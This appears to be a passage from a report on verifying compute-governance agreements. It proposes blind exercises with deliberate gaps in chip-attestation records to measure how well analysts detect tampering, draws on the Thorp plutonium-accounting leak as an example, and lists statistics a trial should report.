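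Neither method tests whether people notice an alarm and respond properly. A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, accidentally tested this in 2005. A broken pipe had released solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The accounting staff were the first to notice a problem, but only eight months after the leak began, and confirming it took another month. In 2001, officials from the plant's owner and the European inspectorate had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

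A blind exercise would test the whole process. An independent coordinator chooses some months at random and asks a cooperating operator to create gaps in them, on dates and nodes the coordinator selects. The other months have only natural gaps. The verifier's analysts receive the usual records and explanations without being told which months have deliberate gaps, and the coordinator keeps a sealed list of those gaps. Ideally, the repair staff don't know either, because the exercise also tests their explanations. No such exercise with chip attestations appears to have been published.

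Measuring power precisely would take many exercises. If analysts detected the tampering in 18 of 20 monthly exercises, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the power is at least 90%, they would need 29 exercises without a miss. That would take a single fleet almost two and a half years, so several operators would have to take part.

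*A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) sets targets for a comparable problem, detecting that one of six reactors has shut down. The targets are a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, a missed-alarm rate of 10% and detection within 30 days. In the example fleet, a monthly count of gaps would meet these targets when at least 36 gaps were deliberate, if the natural rate were known. If that rate varied by 20%, at least 95 gaps would have to be deliberate.

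A trial of attestation tests should report:

- the false-alarm rate in honest months, with separate figures for months that included updates or shared outages
- the missed-alarm rate for each number and pattern of deliberate gaps, with confidence intervals
- the smallest number of deliberate gaps that the tests detected 90% of the time
- the delay between the first deliberate gap and the alarm
- how often the analysts identified the right racks and dates
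- how the verifier estimated the baseline, and how much the natural rate changed during the trial.

A trial of the tests should report the lowest power found for any pattern of tampering as well as the average. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that a whole verification system is roughly as good at detecting violations as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route with the least chance of being caught. If a trial detected 90% of tampering confined to one rack but only 25% of tampering spread across the fleet, the average of 57.5% would give governments too much confidence.
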